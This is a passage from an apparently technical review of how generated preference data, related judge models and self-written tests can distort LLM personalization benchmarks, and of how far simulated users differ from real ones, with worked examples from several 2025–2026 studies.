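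Preference data resembles the data in this experiment in that the model writing the answers has a preference in its prompt, such as a user's love of spicy food, and a student based on the same model then trains on those answers. Nief and colleagues used one preference at a time, whereas a preference dataset has many, and their hidden effects could cancel out. This would be less likely if the generator often repeated the same few preferences. A simple check would be to ask the student about its own tastes before and after training, using the system prompt from the training data.

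## How tests are distorted when related models write, take and grade them

A student model picks up some of its generator's habits, and a test can reward those habits if the same generator, or a related model, wrote the questions or grades the answers. Suppose a developer trains a student on generated preference–query pairs, and it then follows 90% of the preferences in a test. This score could be too high for four reasons:

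- Contamination: the training data contains the test items or close copies of them. The student has already seen the peanut allergy together with the request for Thai restaurants.
- A shared generator: the test items are new, but the model that wrote them also wrote the training pairs. The student has learned to spot preferences as that generator phrases them.
- A self-written test: the model taking the test also wrote it, so the questions may suit what it knows.
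- A related judge: the judge wrote the student's training answers, or is related to the model that did, and favours answers in that style.

One test can have several of these problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, changing the judge doesn't correct for a student model that was trained on the test questions.

### Claude 3 Sonnet's roles in PrefEval

Claude 3 Sonnet took part in nearly every stage of PrefEval. It wrote the candidate pairs, helped filter them, and graded the answers. It was also one of the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested most fully. GPT-4o helped with the filtering, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the persona conversations, and both were also tested on restaurant preferences.

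Claude 3 Sonnet graded each answer with four yes-or-no checks: whether it broke the preference, acknowledged a preference, misstated the preference, and was helpful. The researchers compared its grades with people's judgements on 100 answers for each form of preference. The two agreed on whether the answer followed the preference 97% of the time for explicit preferences, 92% for preferences revealed by a choice, and 96% for those mentioned in a persona's conversation. Agreement on individual checks fell as low as 86%.

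This is good evidence that most of the grades were right, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards Claude 3 Sonnet's own answers. The researchers drew the 100 answers from all models, methods and conversation lengths, and don't report agreement separately for each model. If a sixth of the answers came from Claude 3 Sonnet and all three errors in the explicit sample were in its favour, about 18% of the grades it gave its own answers would be wrong. That is an extreme case, but a sample of this size could easily miss a smaller bias.

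The human check also covers only the grades, not the questions. People could agree with every grade on a test even if its questions happened to suit Claude 3 Sonnet or a student had already trained on them.

The scores don't settle whether using related models to write, take and grade the test distorted the results. With a reminder and ten unrelated turns, Claude 3 Sonnet came first of the six models, at 99.0%, ahead of Mixtral 8x7B at 93.4%. Without help, it came fourth, at 13.4%, behind the much smaller Mistral-7B at 17.4%. Writing the test may have lowered this second score. Claude 3 Sonnet had to write queries whose usual answer would break the preference, and the answer it treated as usual was presumably close to the one it would give itself. Any bias in the judge toward its own style would have raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score with a reminder, but the model may also simply have been the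 best of the six at following one.

PrefEval's multiple-choice version needs no judge. Its scores correlated at 0.73 with the scores for written answers, across six models, five methods and 12 conversation lengths. But reminders and conversation length change the scores by tens of points, so the correlation could be this high even if the judge favoured one model by a few points.

In RealPref, the later test by Guo and colleagues, the two models that did best at writing answers came from the same company as the generator. They were also among the newest models in the test, so their lead may well be real.

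### Copies and shared generators

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked seven models for contamination, a familiar problem with public tests. It used ConStat, which predicts a model's score on a public test from its scores on newly generated ones. A public score well above the prediction suggests that the model was trained on the test. ConStat flagged two models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and four on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The four included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This evidence is indirect, because a model could also do unusually well on human-written questions for other reasons.

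PrefEval's data is public too, so newer models may have trained on it. Generated tests can also be contaminated without any copying, because a repetitive generator can write the same item for both the training set and the test set. In the earlier example, the generator writes one of 20 common preferences on 80% of its calls and one of 1,000 rare ones on the rest. If a developer makes 500 calls for a training set and another 500 for a test set, about 82% of the test items will have a preference that is also in the training set. This includes virtually all of the test items with common preferences and about a tenth of those with rare ones.

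Removing every repeated preference would leave about 90 test items, all about rare preferences, and the score would no longer cover allergies or vegetarian diets. It may be better to keep the repeats and report two scores, one for preferences that appear in the training data and one for those that don't. A repeated preference is also less of a problem than a repeated pair of preference and query. A student model trained on a peanut allergy paired with a query about Thai restaurants still has to work out how the allergy applies to a query about airline meals.

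A shared generator can make a test too easy even when the test repeats nothing from the training data. In the PrefEval fine-tuning experiment, for example, the student was tested on new topics, but the same generator produced the training and test data. Many of the explicit preferences that Zhao and colleagues published as examples are short first-person statements beginning with phrases such as "I refuse to" or "I prefer not to". A student could learn that such statements matter later, which would help on the new topics too, but would help less with a real user who says, "Last time I had satay I ended up in hospital."

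A developer can measure this effect with two generators, A and B. Each writes a training set and a test set, and the developer trains one student on each training set. If S_AB is the score of the student trained on A's pairs and tested on B's, the average advantage from sharing a generator is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\big]$$

Suppose that on A's test, A's student scores 85% and B's student 75%, and that on B's test, B's student scores 80% and A's student 74%. The differences are 10 and 6 percentage points, so G, their average, is 8. Each difference compares two students on the same test, so it doesn't matter if one test is harder. If one training set is better, it raises one difference and lowers the other by a similar amount, so G changes little. However, G doesn't measure habits that both generators share, and Jiang and colleagues found that different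 models often give similar answers.

### Judges that favour their own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models favour student models trained on their outputs. The "preference" in the title refers to which answers the judge favours, not to what a user wants.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 general prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers, producing three students, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from base models because instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's answers. The students then took two general tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers judged which of two students' answers was better.

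Let W_ij be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

A_ij is the average of the two judges' results for model i's student, so each fraction measures how far above that average the student's own teacher rates it.

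On AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, which puts Gemini's figure 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, the score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here.

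The table shows the average score over both tests for each pair of models.

| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. In a separate check, three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the majority human verdicts, and Llama favoured its own least.

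GPT-4o and Llama could both have been biased judges despite their scores near zero, because the formula measures only disagreement between the two. If both chose the GPT-4o student's answer 60% of the time purely because of its style, the score would be zero. A developer who switches from one judge to the other might therefore get the same bias.

#### What carries the bias

The judges didn't need to recognise their students. They did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. But a BERT classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher.

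Part of this came from style. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove features of style, format or wording while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The rest may come from features that the rewriting missed, or from the content of the answers.

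Smaller students had higher leakage scores than larger ones in the same family. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur constantly, such as format. Scores were also higher on more open tasks, such as writing, than on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Recommending restaurants or hotels is closer to the open tasks.

#### How closely related the models must be

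For the next table, Li and colleagues used the Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini and varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote those answers.

| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

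The second row may matter most in practice. A student of a student got nearly the full advantage, even when its training prompts differed from those in the first round. Companies often don't disclose whose outputs their models trained on, so a developer may pick a generator and a judge from different companies without knowing that one learned from the other. The last row is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and their choices may simply have been noisier.

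Mixing in other data reduced the problem without removing it. The researchers replaced part of the training set with answers written by people or by various other models, so that the generator's share ranged from 10% to 70%. The score rose with the generator's share, and there was no threshold below which the problem disappeared.

DPO led to a much lower score than supervised fine-tuning (5.2% compared with 23.6%). But in the DPO experiment, the students first trained on human-written data and then wrote their own answers, and the generator only chose the better answer in each pair. If a generator writes both answers, as it often does for preference data, more of its style could pass to the student. By the same logic, leakage is less of a concern for the student fine-tuned on PrefEval than for Janus, because the PrefEval student wrote its own training answers.

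#### Attempts to correct the judge

Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's bias as a judge. They collected comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one of the two answers came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured bias as the difference between two error rates. For example, if GPT-4 picks the related model in 30% of the cases where people preferred the other answer, and rejects it in 12% of the cases where people preferred the related model, the bias is 18 points.

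| Method | Bias in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method made a large difference, and it needs a separate set of comparisons to estimate the correction. Paraphrasing did not make a large difference, although rewriting answers lowered the leakage score in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different models and measures, and rewriting to remove a particular feature may work better than general paraphrasing.

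PrefEval's grading is less subjective than choosing the better of two answers, since whether a list includes a seafood restaurant is mostly a matter of fact. Leakage is therefore probably smaller, but could still occur. The instructions for checking whether an answer acknowledges a preference include sample phrases such as "Since you mentioned". A student model that had learned such phrases from the judge's answers might get credit more easily than one that handled the preference equally well in different words.

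### Models that write and grade the same test

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a translation test. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote the test graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best.

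If θ_io is the average rank of model i on the test created by model o, and M is the set of models, the self-bias of model i is

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{ii} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{io}$$

A negative number means that the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The table shows the average ranks.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
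| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Gemini, the others' average is (1.509 + 1.457) / 2 = 1.483, so its self-bias is 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261. All three models came first on their own tests, so a developer who used any one of these tests to choose a translator would have chosen the model that made it.

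With only three models, bias in one model's test also affects the self-bias scores of the others. Suppose all three translate equally well, Gemini and Claude create fair tests, and GPT's test unfairly ranks GPT first. Gemini would rank 2 on its own test and on Claude's but 2.5 on GPT's, so its self-bias would be −0.25 even though its test is fair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other models' rankings are an imperfect standard. The size of each model's bias is therefore less certain than the finding that each of the three tests had a different winner.

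#### Writing and grading separately

The researchers also measured each role separately. For the test-set figures, the models wrote the texts and an independent translation metric graded the results. For the judge figures, people wrote the texts and the models only graded.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
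| Grades the answers | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading a test compound, because all three models showed a larger bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test. But Gemini and GPT showed an even larger bias when they only graded. The researchers warn that the grading-only results aren't directly comparable because the texts were different, but those results give no sign that the two biases simply add up. Replacing the judge may matter more than replacing the writer, at least for translation.

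Repetitive texts seem to explain part of the writing bias. The prompts asked for many topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts. In 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's, some four-word phrases recurred ten or more times. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at turning its own broken texts into normal English, which gave it an advantage on its own test.

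To test this explanation, the researchers compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied ones. With the independent metric as the judge, choosing the varied texts reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and eliminated it for Claude (from −0.205 to 0.045). But more varied questions can't correct bias in the grading. When the models also graded, choosing the varied texts still helped Gemini, but Claude's bias fell only from −0.685 to −0.600, and the change for GPT was not statistically significant.

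When the prompt asked for a text together with a reference translation, the models also tended to write texts that were easier for them to translate. A generator asked for a preference, a matching query and an ideal answer might similarly avoid preferences it can't satisfy. Asking only for the preference and query would probably reduce this problem, although in the translation experiment the self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts.

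#### From translation to open-ended chat

Most developers write preference–query pairs in languages that models know well, where Xu and colleagues found much less bias. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The researchers also had each model write open-ended chat prompts and grade the answers.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
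|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

In English chat, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, but GPT showed about as much as it did in Bemba, which suggests that the problem depends on the model. The English results are the most relevant here because chat is closer than translation to answering a user with a preference. But they may understate self-bias for preference–query pairs, because the chat prompts varied by topic, style, difficulty and type of writer, while a generator that writes preferences from a fixed prompt tends to repeat itself even in English.

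A biased test can still be useful when the models differ greatly in quality. Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three open models (from Google, Mistral and Alibaba) in the same order on tests in Bemba. Self-written tests are least reliable for comparing the leading models with one another.

### Wrong answer keys, familiar subjects and familiar style

Translation has no answer key, but many tests do, and a model that writes a wrong answer into the key is likely to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. Yuan and colleagues measured how much this contributes to self-bias. They had seven models generate tests and compared each model's results with those on a human-made test of the same kind. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

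$$R(m, T) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } m \text{ on } T}{\text{average accuracy of reference models on } T}, \qquad B(m) = R(m, T_{\text{own}}) - R(m, T_{\text{human}})$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 69% on the human-made test, where they average 60%. R is 1.25 on the first test and 1.15 on the second, so the self-bias B is 0.10. The actual average B was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. A positive B means that the model does better on its own test, whereas a negative number meant this in the translation study.

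Contamination can hide this bias. A model that has trained on the human-made test gets a higher R on it, so its B falls and may become negative.

The researchers then split the bias into three parts by changing one feature of the test at a time:

- For wrong labels, they kept the human-written questions but had the model write the answer key.
- For question domain, they used the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, rephrase them and write the key.
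- For style, they had the model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human key.

| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Measured total | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap, but wrong labels are clearly the largest. Yuan and colleagues also proved that, on average, models agree with their own keys at least as often as with keys from a randomly chosen model in the group. If model i gives the answer y with probability p_i(y), the difference in expected agreement among T models is

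$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_{y}\big[p_i(y) - p_j(y)\big]^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

For example, suppose one model answers 12 to a question 90% of the time and 15 otherwise, and another does the reverse. Each agrees with its own answer key 82% of the time and with the other's 18% of the time, whichever answer is right.

#### What this means for preferences

A preference–query pair has no single correct answer. For example, many lists of restaurants would suit a user with a peanut allergy. The largest part of the bias therefore doesn't apply directly to tests with written answers, but it does apply to multiple-choice versions, where someone has to mark one option as right, and to labels for whether a preference is in scope. If a generator wrongly labels a recipe translation as a case where the allergy should change the answer, a related model may make the same mistake and get credit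 for it.

Written answers have a similar problem when the judge and the student share a factual error. Suppose a user who avoids silicones asks for a makeup primer. If both models wrongly classify a certain primer as silicone-free, the student will recommend it and the judge will approve. Zhao and colleagues say that PrefEval doesn't check whether recommendations are factually accurate, so its grading could miss such errors. A judge from another model family might catch some of them, but checking the primer's ingredient list would be more reliable.

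Question domain and style are more directly relevant to generated preferences and queries. A generator will tend to write about preferences and places that are common in its training data, and to use phrasing that is common there too. Both effects were small for mathematics and language understanding, but domain may have a larger effect when the questions are about local restaurants or cosmetics.

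#### Using several generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Silencer, combines tests from several generators in four steps:

1. Each generator sees the topic attributes that all the generators proposed, merges the good ones into a new list, and writes questions from it.
2. A randomly chosen generator rephrases each question.
3. All the generators answer each question, and its author uses their answers to revise the key.
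4. A program combines the tests. It gives more weight to a test if the models' scores on it correlate strongly with their scores on the combined test, and it repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

Across three tasks and two ways of generating tests, the method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

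Most of the reduction came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, while combining the tests lowered it to 0.022 with equal weights and 0.014 with the calculated weights. Part of this is dilution, because each of seven generators writes only about a seventh of the questions. Self-bias was also lower with more generators. With equal weights, it was 0.031 with three and 0.008 with seven. The calculated weights hardly helped with three generators, because the program had too few tests to identify the biased ones.

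The weights depend on agreement between tests, so if most of the generators share a flaw, a test that avoids it would get less weight. The human-made tests are also an imperfect standard, since Yuan and colleagues found signs that several models had trained on them.

Most of the method would work for preference–query pairs with some changes. Several generators could pool their topics and each write part of the test. They could also rephrase one another's pairs, but a developer would have to check that the new query doesn't reveal the preference and that "severe allergy" hasn't become "dislike". The generators could vote on whether a preference applies to a query instead of revising an answer key, and people could review their disagreements. The whole method used about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation, which is a modest increase for a test of 1,000 pairs.

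### Safeguards and their gaps

The simplest safeguard is to use separate model families for the generator, the judge and the models under test. This reduces the distortion from self-written tests and related judges, but not from contamination. It is also hard to do completely when a test compares all the leading models, since any strong judge will belong to one of their families. A developer can instead use judges from two or three families and report their results separately. If the ranking changes with the judge, the models are too close for the test to rank reliably. If the ranking stays the same, the judges may still share a bias, as GPT-4o and Llama may have done in the leakage experiment.

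When people write the test items, the test doesn't share a generator with the training data, and no model takes a test it wrote. Human-written items are expensive, especially for preferences, because the writer has to find a query that doesn't mention the preference but whose usual answer would break it. They also don't make the judge any fairer, and models can be trained on them once they are public. Having people edit generated items costs less but gives weaker protection, since the subject and much of the phrasing still come from the generator.

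Splitting the data by generator, with one model writing the training pairs and another the test pairs, prevents a student from doing well just because it has learned one model's phrasing. The two sets can still contain the same pairs, since both models may pair a peanut allergy with Thai food, so the developer also has to search for near-copies. It makes sense to split the data by topic too, to test whether the student can apply what it has learned to new subjects.

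A private test protects best against contamination, but outsiders can't inspect its questions for other flaws. It also becomes less private with use, because testing a model through a company's servers means sending that company the questions. Refreshing the test helps only if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones. Another 500 calls with the same prompt would mostly return the same common preferences, so each new version needs different topics, seed examples or generators. The developer should also run some older models on the new version, because higher scores could otherwise just mean that the questions are easier.

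People have to grade a separate sample of answers from each model to check whether the judge is fair to all of them, because none of these measures shows that. The samples have to be fairly large. If the judge misgrades 5% of a model's answers, an estimate of that error rate from 100 answers could be off by about four percentage points either way, and one from 400 answers by about two. Researchers could also use the same human grades to correct the judge, with the method that worked best for Li and colleagues.

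## How closely generated preferences match those of real users

A developer who uses a private test and an unrelated judge may still learn little about real users, because the users in the test are invented. A model that follows 90% of generated preferences may do worse with real people because they may hold different preferences, or the same ones in different proportions. They may also express their preferences in ways a generator rarely does, and be less consistent from one week to the next.

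### Which preferences people hold

On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 of these votes. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. Only 21 categories appeared in at least 1% of the votes, but they covered over 89% of the original list. Clarity was a likely reason for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. Many votes had more than one reason.

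To check GPT-4o's reasons for the votes, 50 people each looked at 20 votes and chose likely reasons from a list. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible, but the participants were explaining strangers' votes, and the voters themselves may have had different reasons.

These preferences differ in kind from PrefEval's. Nearly everyone wants clear and accurate answers, so an assistant can satisfy most of these preferences without remembering anything about the user. A vote between two explanations of Python code can't reveal a peanut allergy, so the Arena data doesn't show how common allergies are among users. PrefEval doesn't show this either, because it includes about 50 pairs per topic regardless of how often people ask about that topic.

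#### Skew in generated personas

Many pipelines begin with a generated person, and any skew in that person can carry over to the preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured this with about a million personas from six open models. They compared four kinds of persona:

- The simplest had only an age, sex, race and US state, sampled from census data.
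- The second added facts such as income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed lists.
- The third added open-ended attributes, such as politics and leisure interests.
- The fourth was a free description that a model wrote from the census data.

Models then voted in simulated presidential elections as these personas. The census-only personas came closest to the real results, and the simulated vote moved further left as models wrote more of the persona. In a simulation of the 2024 election with Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic. The same model answered for all four kinds of persona, so its own political leaning can't explain the difference between them. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, was an exception to the leftward shift and leaned clearly to the right.

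The skew extended to everyday tastes, which matter more for preference–query pairs. Personas with more generated detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no real answers to these questions, so the results show a shift in taste but not which personas were more accurate. Longer descriptions were also more positive, with words such as "love", "proud" and "community" common and hardship largely absent. A model that generates preferences from such profiles might write many for electric cars but few for the cheapest option from users who have lost a job.

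Generated people can also be too predictable from their demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that models treat demographic identity as far more predictive of attitudes than it is. This happened for nearly every combination of question and group, and larger models didn't fix it. If the older users in a training set always dislike apps, a student model could learn to guess preferences from age instead of using what people say.

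#### When generated choices are more varied than real ones

Generated preferences aren't always less varied than real ones. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated and real choices between designs in 78 tasks. It measured how evenly the choices were spread with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of people who choose option i out of k. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 if all options are equally popular. With four designs, shares of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% give 0.87, while 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% give 0.94. The study's averages were similar, at 0.86 for people and 0.93 for models, so people had clearer favourites on average. In a few tasks, however, people were evenly divided and the models all chose the same option.

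In their study of real and synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues also found that real users aren't always more varied than synthetic ones. The average embedding distance between users, based on attributes such as preferences and occupations, was 0.656 for WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, compared with 0.689 for the synthetic dataset PrefEval and 0.649 for another, CUPID. Many WildChat users only talk about coding. But WildChat was large enough for the researchers to select 5,000 users with an average distance of 0.737, higher than in any of the three synthetic datasets they tested.

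### How much individual users differ

A test on generated preferences usually produces a single ranking of models, which is most useful if people broadly agree with it. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested for such agreement by ranking 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They then calculated the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, using only models the user had voted on.

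The result depended heavily on the ranking method. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote. With the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the model strengths that best explain all of a user's votes at once, the average was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

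But the low correlations could also come from too few votes. These users asked an average of 59 different questions. With two models per vote, each of the 20 models would appear only about six times per user. Bradley–Terry can give an extreme score to a model that won its only two contests, whereas Elo moves that model's score only slightly from its starting value. This may be why the two methods produce such different results from the same votes.

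A standard formula shows how much noise can matter:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{user}}\;\rho_{\text{overall}}}$$

Each ρ is the reliability of a ranking, the correlation expected between two rankings made from separate sets of votes of the same size. Even if a user's taste exactly matched a perfectly reliable overall ranking, the observed correlation would be only 0.43 if the user's own ranking had a reliability of 0.18. The researchers could estimate this reliability by splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings, but they don't report doing so.

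Some evidence suggests that the differences between users are real. A model that used the topics and style of a user's questions predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than using the average. However, the researchers tested the model on only 18 users and chose its design by its performance on those same users, so the improvement is probably smaller for new users.

### How users express their preferences

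Even when a generated user wants the same thing as a real one, the conversation can look quite different. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, separated the two by giving simulated users real goals. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted what each user was trying to achieve, and had 24 models play users with those goals. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real users in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q:

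$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. The first row of the table compares the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
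| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real chats | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators were far from matching real users, especially on writing tasks. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlaps with the test data. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced the terse messages and blunt orders of real users, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom express. Some of the gap may arise because the simulated users talked to a newer assistant than the real users did, and people may have less reason to be blunt when the assistant gets things right.

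Preference–query pairs could easily have the same problem. A generated user might write "I have a severe peanut allergy, so I'd appreciate your help finding somewhere safe", where a real one might write "no peanuts".

#### Rewriting real messages

One way to keep the variety of real users' messages is to have a model rewrite them instead of inventing new ones. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, took 100,000 pairs of messages from the politics board of 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove the toxic content. They also had the model write 100,000 conversations from scratch, then plotted the embeddings of 10,000 examples from each set.

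The rewritten messages covered the same area as the originals, while the fully synthetic conversations formed a separate cluster with several dense clumps. The synthetic conversations also shared more two-word phrases with one another. Their average overlap score was 0.012, compared with 0.0038 for the rewritten messages and 0.0037 for the originals.

The separate cluster is partly due to a difference in subject, because a model asked for ordinary conversations is unlikely to write about what people discuss on 4chan. The dense clumps and repeated phrases are better evidence that the synthetic set lacked variety. For preferences, a developer could start with real remarks about food or travel and change only the details that might identify someone.

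### How consistent people are

A preference in PrefEval holds for the whole conversation, but people's interests shift from day to day. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared real and synthetic users over three months. It measured daily drift by taking all of a user's interests across two consecutive days and calculating the fraction that appeared on only one of them. A user interested in food, travel and sport on Monday, and in food and music on Tuesday, would have a drift of 0.75, because three of the four interests appeared on only one day. The average was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic ones, whose interests mostly stayed the same and then changed abruptly.

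This measures people's interests, which aren't quite the same as their preferences. For example, someone who stops asking about restaurants may still have a peanut allergy. But tastes in films or holidays may well change along with interests, and an assistant trained only on fixed preferences might keep applying an old one.

Simulated users can also make a method for learning preferences look better than it is. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), Gröner and Chiou had an assistant summarise articles for a given audience, such as children or managers. A user edited each summary, and the assistant tried to learn from the edits. When GPT-4o simulated the user, summaries from both learning methods needed less editing than the baseline's after one article, but later summaries did not improve further.

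With 30 real people, one of the two methods showed no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The other did improve, but only eight people used it, and they seem to have mostly deleted sentences, perhaps because they were tired. People also edited differently from GPT-4o, the simulated user: their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also wrote the original summaries, so the same model produced the text and judged it.

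*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences a model reports on someone's behalf depend on how the question is asked. People's stated preferences also depend on wording, so according to the paper, what matters is whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Its audit doesn't include the human answers needed for that comparison.

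### Training on generated users and testing on people

The most direct test of generated preferences is whether training on them helps real users. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *FSPO*. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, gives the student model a few response pairs, with the user's choice in each, and trains it to answer new questions in a way the same user would like. Each preference in their data is therefore a choice between two answers, and the student has to infer from these choices what the user wants.

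For the version they tested on people, the researchers generated 1,500 personas from combinations of age, location and gender. They had GPT-4o write some questions that anyone might ask and others suited to a particular trait, such as a question about retirement. To get varied answers, they asked for different viewpoints on each question, then had several models write an answer from each viewpoint. The average similarity between answers was 0.71, compared with 0.94 when one small model answered repeatedly.

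They also made the personas more consistent. A persona whose description doesn't mention diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a fact to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. This reduced the average unnormalised entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13. For a choice between two answers, these values correspond to splits of about 66 to 34 and 97 to 3.

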